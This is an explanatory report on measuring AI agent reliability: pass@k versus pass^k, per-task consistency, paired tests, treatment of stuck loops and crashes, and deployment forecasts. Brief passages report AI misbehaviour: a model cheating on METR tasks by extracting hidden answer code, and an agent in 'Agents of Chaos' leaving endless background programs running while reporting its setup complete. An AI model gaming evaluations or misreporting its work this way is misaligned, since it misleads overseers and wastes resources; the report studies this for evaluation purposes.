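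*Incident-Arena* (2026), which tests agents on software incidents, uses the shortcut. It ran GPT-6 Astra 15 times on each of its 20 tasks and raised each task's observed pass rate to the third or fifth power. For a task with 12 successes in 15 runs, this gives a pass^5 of 33%, compared with 26% from the standard formula. GPT-6 Astra's reported pass^5 of 32.8% is therefore probably somewhat too high.

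The evaluator should calculate both measures for each task and then average over tasks. Raising the overall success rate to a power gives the wrong answer whenever tasks differ in difficulty. For Agent B, this gives a pass^8 of 43% when the true value is 90%.

### What results for individual tasks add

An agent's success rate can vary greatly between tasks. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) had models attempt 507 business tasks, such as refunds and booking changes, 20 times each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of its runs. It passed 241 tasks every time, never passed 106, and had mixed results on the other 160. If it had the same chance of success on every task, its chance of passing any particular task all 20 times would be only about 0.03% (0.665²⁰).

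The 106 tasks that Claude Opus 5 never passed account for about 62% of its failed runs. An evaluator should check these tasks for faults first, because Anthropic finds that when a frontier model fails a task in all of many attempts, the task is usually broken. But faults can't explain all 106, because the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B solved at least 52 of them. It passed 89.35% of the tasks at least once, leaving only 54 that it never passed.

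Qwen3.8-27B passed only 10.9% of the tasks all 20 times. Li and colleagues then trained it on tasks of this kind, which raised its average success rate from 51.7% to 60.8%. Milletarì and Kundu found that pass@20 barely changed, while pass^5 and pass^20 rose. The training seems to have made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve sometimes, without enabling it to solve many new ones. Learning to solve new tasks could also have raised the average, so the average alone wouldn't show which had happened.

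A steady total can also hide unstable results on individual tasks. Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, tested GLM-5.1 five times on 16 coding scenarios, each with a neutral and an impolite simulated user. Its overall quality score varied little between the five passes, with a mean of 67.3 and a standard deviation of 0.9. The results for the 32 combinations of scenario and user were much less uniform:

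| Successes in five runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 15 |

GLM-5.1 always passed 15 combinations, never passed one, and had mixed results on 16. The mixed combinations are the natural place to look for occasional loops, because the evaluator can compare a failed run with a successful run of the same task. The agent may also sometimes fail on some of the 15, since an agent with a 90% success rate on a task has a 59% chance of passing it five times in a row.

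In Guan, Lin and colleagues' *ComponentBench* (2026), two passes had identical totals. The test asks agents to operate parts of web pages, such as sliders and date pickers. GPT-5 mini, working only from screenshots, passed 52.5% of 278 tasks in both passes, but 17.3% of the tasks changed outcome. The reported overlap between the two sets of passed tasks allows a reconstruction of the counts:

| | Passed the second time | Failed the second time |
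|---|---|---|
| Passed the first time | 122 | 24 |
| Failed the first time | 24 | 108 |

The agent did not change between these passes, yet 24 tasks went from failed to solved and another 24 went from solved to failed. A developer who had changed the agent between passes and looked only at the newly solved tasks could easily have concluded that the change had worked.

Comparing runs of the same task can also show what a failed run left out. In *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), agents follow aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, with three runs per task. For 10 of the 12 models, more than half of the required steps omitted in a failed run appeared in at least one of the other two runs. In those cases, the model could perform the step but didn't do so consistently.

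### Testing whether an agent became more consistent

A paired test compares two versions of an agent on the same tasks, so differences in difficulty between tasks largely cancel out. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) use two such tests on OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks that they ran three times in each setting.

McNemar's test looks only at tasks that move into or out of the group the agent always solves. If b tasks enter this group and c tasks leave it, the test statistic is

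(b − c)² / (b + c).

With 30 tasks entering and 10 leaving, the statistic is 20²/40 = 10. A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level, so this imbalance is unlikely to be due to chance. With 110 entering and 90 leaving, the net gain is still 20 tasks, but the statistic is only 20²/200 = 2, which is not significant. An evaluator should therefore report both counts and the difference.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test counts an improvement from one success in three runs to two, which McNemar's test ignores. For each task, the evaluator subtracts the old number of successes from the new number, drops the tasks that didn't change, and ranks the remaining changes by size. Suppose the changes are +1, +1, −1, +2 and +3. The three changes of size one share ranks 1 to 3, so each gets a rank of 2, and the larger two get ranks 4 and 5. The improvements' ranks add up to 2 + 2 + 4 + 5 = 13, and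 the single decline has a rank of 2. The test calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. With only five changed tasks, the result can't be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test, even if all five improve.

Using both tests helped Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues measure the effect of rewriting ambiguous task instructions. With GPT-5, the number of tasks the agent solved in all three runs rose by 48. With Kimi K2.5, it rose by only nine, which was not significant. However, Kimi K2.5 gained an average of 0.14 successes per task, which was significant under the Wilcoxon test. The clearer instructions therefore seem to have helped Kimi K2.5 too, but often not enough for it to succeed in all three runs.

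They also found that setting the temperature to 0 lowered the number of consistently solved tasks by 20 for a Qwen model and raised it by 20 for OpenCUA, a model trained to operate computers. In both cases pass^3 stayed well below the single-run success rate, so the agents still weren't consistent.

Three runs per task are too few to classify individual tasks reliably. An agent with a 90% chance of success has a 73% chance of passing a task three times in a row, so if the same test were run twice, about 40% of such tasks would pass all three runs in one test but not the other. McNemar's test allows for this because random changes should occur in both directions about equally often. To test whether a change to the agent reduced loops, the evaluator can apply the Wilcoxon test to the number of stuck runs per task. But if the agent gets stuck in only 2% of runs, about 94% of tasks will have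 no stuck runs in three attempts, so a real improvement will be hard to detect.

### Showing the spread of graded scores

Some tests give graded scores, such as a bank balance or the share of work completed. *CausalDS* (2026), a test of causal reasoning in data analysis, extends the idea behind pass@k and pass^k to such scores by estimating the expected best and worst of k attempts. The earlier agent scored 100 in nine runs and 0 in the tenth. If an evaluator picks three of those ten runs at random, there is a 30% chance that they include the zero, so the expected worst score is 70 and the expected best is 100. For an agent that always scores 90, both are 90.

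*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analysis, reports the gap between the highest and lowest scores in three attempts at a task. The gap averages 30 points for the erratic agent and zero for the steady one. With more attempts, the gap tends to grow and the worst score tends to fall, so comparing agents on either measure is fair only if they all have the same number of runs. The worst run is most useful when one failure can do serious damage. The evaluator should then publish that run's transcript or a summary of it, because the score alone doesn't show what went wrong.

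A quantile depends less on a single run, but it can hide rare failures. The 5th percentile is the score that 5% of runs fall below. If 9% of runs get stuck and score zero, the 5th percentile is zero, but if only 2% get stuck, it is the score of an ordinary successful run.

A histogram avoids this problem when there are enough runs. With five or ten runs, listing every score is clearer. With several tasks, the evaluator should also plot some tasks separately, because pooling scores from an easy task and a hard one can produce two peaks even if neither task does so alone.

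To check whether two peaks are more than noise, the evaluator can compare the histogram with what a single success rate would produce. *CUA-SWE* (2026), which tests agents on visual software engineering, gives the data for three attempts at each task. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67.6% of its attempts at web tasks:

| Successes in three attempts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed share of tasks | 25.0% | 8.3% | 5.6% | 61.1% |
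| Expected if every task had a 67.6% success rate | 3.4% | 21.3% | 44.4% | 30.9% |

If GPT-6 Astra had the same success rate on every task, the most common result would be two successes in three runs, but that was the rarest result observed. The observed percentages correspond to 36 tasks. GPT-6 Astra never solved nine of them, while a single success rate would predict about one unsolved task. The two peaks are therefore very unlikely to be noise. They show that some of these tasks are much harder for GPT-6 Astra than others, but not whether it got stuck on the hard ones.

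A pass-fail grader creates a different kind of false peak. Suppose ten runs score 71, 73, 75 and so on up to 89, and the pass mark is 80. The pass-fail results split into five successes and five failures, although the scores have no gap in the middle. Evaluators can see this by looking at the scores before the grader applies the pass mark.

When a task has no numerical score, partial credit can serve the same purpose. *Incident-Arena* reports how many of the tracked actions an agent completed as well as whether it passed. In one of its three applications, GPT-6 Astra completed 100% of the tracked actions but passed only 53.3% of runs. In another, it completed 97.7% and passed 67.8%. When the agent failed in these two applications, it had usually completed the tracked actions but missed some other requirement, which a reader couldn't tell from the pass rates alone.

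### Three success rates from the same 100 runs

Even when everyone agrees on what happened in each run, the success rate depends on which runs the evaluator counts. Suppose 100 runs end like this:

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Success | 84 |
| Stuck in a loop | 9 |
| Wrong answer | 4 |
| Infrastructure crash | 3 |

These results allow at least three success rates:

| Runs counted | Success rate | What it estimates |
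|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 84/100 = 84% | How often a user of the whole system gets a correct result |
| All except crashes | 84/97 = 86.6% | How often the agent succeeds when the infrastructure works |
| Only runs that ended in an answer | 84/88 = 95.5% | How often an answer is correct, once the agent has given one |

The three crashed runs can't change the overall success rate much. It would be 87% if all three had succeeded and 84% if none had. Leaving them out gives 86.6%, but doing so assumes that the crashes were unrelated to how the runs were going, so the evaluator needs independent grounds for excluding them.

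The 95.5% is useful to someone deciding whether to trust a finished answer. If runs get stuck or crash at random, it also estimates the success rate of a system that detects and restarts every such run until it gets an answer. It doesn't estimate how well the agent would do if it never got into loops, since the stuck runs may have been on harder tasks. Getting stuck can also raise an agent's score on this measure. An agent that succeeds in 50 runs and loops in the other 50 would score 100%.

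The evaluator can learn more by splitting the success rate into three parts:

success rate = (1 − loop rate) × success rate without a loop + loop rate × recovery rate.

Suppose 14 of the 97 runs that didn't crash contained a loop, and the agent recovered and succeeded in five of them. The loop rate is 14/97 = 14.4%, and the recovery rate is 5/14 = 35.7%. The other 83 runs produced 79 successes and the four wrong answers, a success rate of 95.2%. The success rate across all 97 runs is therefore 0.856 × 95.2% + 0.144 × 35.7% ≈ 86.6%.

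Another agent could reach the same 86.6% if it looped in only four runs, recovered in none of them, and gave wrong answers in nine of the other 93 runs. Its developers should work mainly on wrong answers. Loops are the more obvious place to start for the agent with 14 looping runs.

These counts need a rule for runs that fit two categories. In ComponentBench, 55.8% of 8,864 failed runs ended with a repeated action, but Guan and colleagues classified only 11.2% as mainly loop failures. In one run, GPT-5.4 mini had to reorder cards on a project board to match a reference panel. It misread the panel, concluded that the order was already right, and spent all 20 steps reporting that it had finished. The run ended in a loop, but the misreading came first. Evaluators can avoid this ambiguity by recording each run's ending and its suspected cause in separate columns.

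Runs can also disappear from a score without explanation. Kimi K2.6 ranked last in AgentLens with a pass rate of 42.9%, which matches 9 successes in 21 runs. The full test has 32 runs, but Podivilov and colleagues' review of the model's tool use also covers only 21. If the 11 missing runs counted as failures, the pass rate would be 28%.

The remaining runs are hard to interpret too. Podivilov and colleagues attribute malformed tool calls to a bug in the software of OpenRouter, the service that provided the model. In 15 of the 21 runs, the agent kept sending nearly the same malformed call even after error messages listed the missing fields. The score therefore reflects how Kimi K2.6 performed through OpenRouter at the time, and is weak evidence about the model itself.

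### When one disputed category decides the result

In the invented example, moving the three crashes changed the success rate by less than three points. Disputed runs mattered far more in METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which estimated the model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The disputed runs there were cases of cheating, which METR counts as exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold.

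| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three use the same runs. Discarding the disputed runs left METR with no data for several especially informative long tasks, so this option is less neutral than it looks. The upper end of the interval rose to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied partly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

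Discarding stuck runs can cause the same problem if most of them are on long tasks. Before discarding any, the evaluator should count how many runs would remain for each task. If different ways of handling stuck runs lead to different conclusions, the report should give the results for each and say which method the evaluator chose before seeing the results.

### A short reporting template

Milletarì and Kundu recommend reporting the average success rate, pass@k and pass^k together, with their uncertainty and enough detail to show which tasks got worse. A report on an agent that sometimes gets stuck also needs the loop counts and an account of how every excluded run was treated. The example below uses the same 100 runs, five on each of 20 tasks, and counts crashes as failures unless otherwise noted.

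| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Setup | Model version, scaffold, temperature, reasoning effort, provider and dates |
| Sample | 20 tasks × 5 runs, fixed in advance |
| Budget | 400 steps per run; no run reached the limit without being in a loop |
| Outcomes | 84 successes, 9 stuck, 4 wrong answers, 3 crashes |
| Main success rate | 84% of all runs, with a standard error of 6.1 points (clustered by task) |
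| Other treatments | 86.6% without crashes; 95.5% of runs that ended in an answer |
| Loop definition | Same call and same result three times within 20 steps, with no change to the files or test results |
| Loops | 14 runs with a loop, of which 5 recovered and succeeded |
| Results by task | 13 tasks always passed, 1 never, 6 mixed |
| Consistency | pass@5 of 95%, pass^5 of 65% |
| Exclusions | The 3 crashed runs, each with its task, reason and stop message |
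| Transcripts | All 9 stuck runs, plus a random sample of the others |

The table should come with a file that has one row per run and lists the task, the outcome, whether the run contained a loop, the number of steps and the stop reason. Readers who disagree with a label or an exclusion can then recalculate the results.

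## What an occasional loop says about capability, reliability and risk

The example report above lists 84 successes and 9 stuck runs out of 100. For judging whether a model could do something dangerous, 84% may be too low, because somebody might be able to fix the loops. For a company that wants to know how often the agent will finish its work, 84% is right, because a stuck run is unfinished work. Neither number helps much in estimating how much damage the agent could do, since one stuck agent may reread a file for an hour while another sends the same refund a hundred times.

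### A fixable loop doesn't show inability

Companies and governments test models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, partly to find an upper bound on what the models can do. One success is enough to show that a model can do a task, but a failure shows only that it didn't do the task with that prompt, those tools and that budget. People who get hold of the model later can change all three, and they can keep trying. An agent that gets stuck in 90% of its runs and succeeds in the rest has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts (1 − 0.9²⁰).

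METR ran into this problem in 2024 with OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. According to the models' system card (OpenAI, 2024), METR had two weeks with an early version of o1-preview and six days with a later one. In a basic scaffold, the models had trouble using tools and responding to feedback. After METR adapted the scaffold, for example by having the model choose among several options at each step, o1-preview matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model METR had tested. An upper bound on o1-preview's capability based on the first scaffold would therefore have been too low.

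METR concluded that neither model had exceeded the best public model but that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities", partly because many failures still looked fixable after the changes to the scaffold. Such failures were common at the time. When METR sorted 152 failed runs by a GPT-4o agent, it classed 51% as spurious and attributed only 45% to real limits.

METR warns that treating failures as spurious when they aren't can overestimate what a model can do, so an evaluator shouldn't count every loop that looks fixable as a success. Suppose a test of a dangerous ability has 100 runs, with 30 successes, 45 loops that look fixable and 25 other failures. The measured success rate is 30%, but it could be as high as 75% if fixing the loops made all 45 of those runs succeed. If the developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that reaches 50%, it can't tell from this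 result whether they are needed.

Rerunning some of the stuck runs with a fix narrows the range. If the evaluator reruns 20 of the 45, chosen at random, and 5 succeed, the estimate becomes 30 + 45 × 0.25, or about 41%. But 5 successes in 20 are consistent with a rate of up to 47% among the stuck runs, which would bring the total to 51%, so the evaluator still can't quite rule out 50%.

### The objection from long tasks

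An agent that can't keep making progress arguably lacks an ability, however much it knows. A person who understood every part of a project but regularly spent days repeating the same failed step couldn't complete the project alone. This matters more for longer tasks. If an agent has a 5% chance of getting permanently stuck in each hour of work, it will get through a one-hour task 95% of the time but a 40-hour task only 13% of the time (0.95⁴⁰).

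This is a good argument against ignoring loops, but not every loop is a limit on capability. A simple addition to the scaffold can remove most of the apparent limit. Suppose the scaffold saves the agent's work every hour and restarts a stuck agent once from the last save. If loops occur at random, the agent now fails in a given hour only when it gets stuck twice, which happens 0.25% of the time, so it completes the 40-hour task in about 90% of attempts.

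The same addition would do little for an agent that can't find the next step, because the agent would get stuck again at the same point. In that case, the loop is good evidence of a real limit. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether a modest fix leads to success, which an evaluator can test.

The risk also depends on whether someone is there to break the loop. A criminal using a model can watch it and restart it. A loop that only a human can break is stronger evidence of safety when the concern is a model acting without human help. Even then, the evidence is not very strong, because a capable model could run several copies of itself or write a program to restart stuck ones. A test for this kind of risk should give the agent the chance to do so.

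### For dependable use, the loop counts

A company that relies on an agent gets its stuck runs as well as its good ones, so the possibility of a fix doesn't justify leaving stuck runs out of an evaluation before the fix is made. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) measures reliability with twelve metrics in four groups, adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. None of the metrics counts loops, but loops can affect the results in all four groups.

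| Dimension | What it measures | How an occasional loop could show up |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have similar results, steps and costs | Some runs of a task succeed and others get stuck |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Loops start after a tool error, or only with one wording |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | The agent is as confident after a stuck run as after a good one |
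| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are | The agent repeats a forbidden or costly action |

The most relevant metric is outcome consistency, which is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the observed success rate on each task. A task that the agent always passes or always fails scores 1, and one that it passes half the time scores 0. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of its runs and gets stuck in the rest. Its true consistency is 0.8², or 0.64, if it gets stuck at random, but 1 if it always gets stuck on the same 10% of tasks.

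An agent can therefore score high on outcome consistency by failing consistently, so the score means little without the success rate. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the most accurate of 15 agents succeeds 80.0% of the time and has an outcome consistency of 0.85. The least accurate succeeds only 16.7% of the time but scores 0.80. The agent with the lowest consistency, 0.55, succeeds about half the time.

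An earlier version of the metric penalized occasional failures too heavily because a mistake in its variance formula gave any task with mixed results a score of 0. An agent that succeeded in four of five runs therefore looked as inconsistent as one that succeeded half the time. The corrected formula gives the first agent 0.36. This formula describes the observed runs, as Princeton intended, but it tends to overestimate future consistency when there are few runs. For an agent with a true success rate of 90%, the score averages 0.71 over many sets of five runs, compared with the true value of 0.64.

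Rabanser and colleagues ran each model five times per task on 26 verified airline tasks from τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, code and files. The newest models they tested came out in April and May 2026, so the results don't cover current frontier models. Accuracy rose steadily over two years of releases, but overall reliability improved only a little. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

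These findings show that inconsistency persists, but they don't show how much of it comes from loops, because a wrong answer in one run out of five lowers the score as much as a stuck run does. Each benchmark used a single scaffold, and Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to 0 wherever the model allowed it, a setting that can make loops more common.

Two of the other metrics could easily lead an evaluator to underestimate the problem of loops. Resource consistency compares resource use across successful runs of the same task. The agent from the restart example needs 30 steps in nine runs and loops for 300 in the tenth. Its successful runs all take the same number of steps, so it gets a perfect score of 1. Including the stuck run gives a mean of 57 steps and a standard deviation of 81, which lowers the score to e^(−81/57), or 0.24. Leaving out failures makes sense for measuring resource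 use separately from success, but a company has to pay for the stuck run too.

The second is fault robustness, on which most models score close to the maximum. Rabanser and colleagues introduced faults, such as timeouts, into 20% of calls. But in their published pseudocode, the software then retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. Only 10.5% of the faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) remain after all three retries, so the agent would see an error in about 2% of calls. High scores under these conditions are weak evidence that an agent won't loop when a tool stops working.

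Reliability needs to be measured separately from capability as long as models sometimes fail. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that never fails would also be reliable, but they point out that no current model is close to that on realistic tasks. A developer can block or fix a known set of tasks that an agent fails, but failures that affect different tasks in different runs are much harder to guard against.

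How much an occasional loop matters also depends on whether somebody is watching the agent. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time can be a useful coding assistant, because a programmer notices when it is stuck and steps in. In that setting, a loop is often less harmful than a wrong answer, which looks finished. For unattended work, Princeton researchers consider a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures unacceptable.

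### What the agent does while it is stuck

The harm from a loop depends mostly on which action the agent repeats. Suppose an agent gets stuck in 1% of 10,000 runs, and each of the 100 stuck runs lasts 300 steps at one cent per step. If the agent only rereads files, the loops cost $300. If it sends one customer a $40 refund on every third step, each stuck run costs $4,000 in refunds, and all 100 cost $400,000. Even if only two of the loops involve refunds, those two cost $8,000, far more than the $300 spent on computing. A limit of two refunds per customer would reduce the $8,000 to $160, although the agent would still get stuck just as often.

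An evaluator should therefore record what the repeated calls change, as well as how many there are. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful scale, sorting agents' actions into twelve classes, largely by how easily someone can reverse them. Reading data changes nothing, and a person can throw away a draft. Messages to customers are hard to take back, and payments are irreversible. It also matters whether repeating an action adds to its effect. Setting a customer's address to the same value fifty times does no more than setting it once, but sending the same email fifty times is a problem.

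Some consequences continue after the run appears to be over. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), six agents ran around the clock with their own virtual machines, email accounts and chat access. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail, including by getting them into loops. In one case, two agents kept replying to each other for at least nine days. Together they used about 60,000 tokens, less than 3% of what the joint testing exercise allowed for a single run. But the exchange had no planned end, and nobody would have known in advance how many tokens it would use. The agents also designed a coordination protocol that nobody had requested, so the exchange wasn't pure repetition.

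In another case, an agent started two background programs that would run forever, then reported that the setup was complete. When asked about doing the same for ten files, it correctly listed the problems, including wasted resources and programs that would be hard to stop. But it left the two existing programs running and offered to build a larger version.

Most loop detectors would miss this, because the agent's transcript ends normally and the repetition happens in programs it left running. A typical test harness also deletes the environment after each run, which removes the evidence. To find these programs, the evaluator has to keep the environment for a while after the agent reports success, then list the running programs, scheduled jobs and outgoing messages.

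Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, so their cases can't be used to estimate how often they do. Not every attempt to cause one worked, and one agent stopped after checking its files for about three minutes and finding nothing new. People can also overreact to an apparent loop. Before these tests, an owner shut down an agent that seemed stuck in an endless exchange with another, then learned that a person had been prompting them every few messages.

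### From the test to real use

An agent with a low loop rate can still get stuck often if it runs many times. If each run has a 1% chance of getting stuck, the chance of at least one stuck run in n runs is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which reaches 50% at 69 runs. A company that makes 200 runs a day should expect an average of two stuck runs a day and at least one on 87% of days.

The uncertainty in the measured rate also makes these forecasts uncertain. After three loops in 100 test runs, the plausible rates range from 0.6% to 8.5%, so it could take anywhere from 8 to about 110 runs before a loop becomes more likely than not. Even if none of the 100 test runs loops, the true rate could still be almost 3%, or nearly 300 stuck runs in 10,000.

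If a few tasks cause most of the loops, the loops may mostly affect a few users. For example, if one user in 100 has a task that always causes a loop, that user's agent never works, even though the overall loop rate is only 1%.

The mix of tasks can change the loop rate more than chance does. Suppose an agent gets stuck in 1% of runs on easy tasks and 20% on hard ones. If a tenth of the tasks are hard, the overall rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. If half are hard, it is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.5%.

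| Share of hard tasks | Overall loop rate | Runs until a loop is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 69 |
| 10% | 2.9% | 24 |
| 25% | 5.75% | 12 |
| 50% | 10.5% | 7 |

The mix of tasks can even change which of two agents looks better. An agent that gets stuck in 4% of runs on both kinds of task looks worse than this one in a test where a tenth of the tasks are hard, but much better in a job where half of them are.

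To forecast how often an agent will loop, the evaluator needs a separate loop rate for each kind of task and an estimate of how common each kind is in real use. Hard tasks should usually make up a larger share of the test than they do of real use. If 100 of 1,000 runs are on hard tasks and 20 of those loop, the 95% interval for the hard-task rate is 13% to 29%. The forecast for a job in which half the tasks are hard is then about 7% to 15%. If 500 of the runs are on hard tasks and 100 of those loop, the forecast narrows to between 9% and 12%. (Both forecasts treat the easy-task rate as exactly 1%.) The evaluator has to weight the two rates by the real mix of tasks, because the raw average reflects the test's artificial mix.

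Reliability engineers call the distribution of demands on a system its operational profile. Rabanser and colleagues argue that general-purpose agents don't have a fixed one, since users can ask for anything and websites and tools keep changing. The calculation works well for a refund agent with a year of customer requests on file. For a general assistant, it's better to publish the separate rates and let each user weight them by their own mix of requests.

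### What a report may claim, and for how long

A loop rate belongs to the setup that produced it, and broader claims need evidence from more setups. The table uses invented results.

| Claim about | Evidence it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A model | Similar results in several scaffolds, including ones that nobody tuned for a competing model | "Model A got stuck in 1% to 3% of runs in each of four scaffolds." |
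| A model with its scaffold | Enough runs of that combination on a described set of tasks | "In Scaffold 1, Model A got stuck in 16 of 200 runs (8%, interval 5% to 13%)." |
| A deployed product | Runs of the complete product, with its restarts, limits and permissions, on the tasks users bring | "In September, 0.4% of customer requests ended in a stuck run." |

A product can do better than its model because it restarts stuck runs, or worse because its tools are unreliable. Hsu and colleagues therefore propose that banks tie every reliability claim to a specific deployment, including the model version, scaffold, tools, permissions, hosting and date. Their framework is a working draft, but this rule is sensible for other agents too. Under the framework, a company's own tests can show that no critical control failed under the tested conditions, and an outside assessor can confirm this, but neither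 makes the result comparable with another company's.

An old loop rate is no longer a valid measurement after a change to the model version, prompt, tools, memory, temperature, reasoning effort or inference provider, because any of these changes can start or stop loops. It is still useful for planning the next test. If only the task mix has changed, the evaluator can reweight the existing rates, but new kinds of tasks always need new runs. If the company adds automatic restarts, the rate for single attempts still holds, but the rate for the product doesn't.

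Changing the test can also invalidate a comparison over time. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks, changed 53 existing ones and moved to different evaluation software. If an evaluator makes changes like these between testing an old agent and a new one, a lower loop rate could come from clearer tasks or better evaluation software. To compare the two agents, the evaluator then has to run the old one on the new test as well.

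Providers can change a model or its software without telling users, so a small test is worth repeating regularly. If an agent has been established to get stuck in 1% of runs, the evaluator could make 100 new runs and investigate if at least four get stuck. This rule would raise a false alarm in about 2% of tests. It would detect a rise to 5% in about three out of four tests, but a rise to 2% in only about one out of seven. A company that needs to detect a doubling of the rate therefore needs a much larger test.
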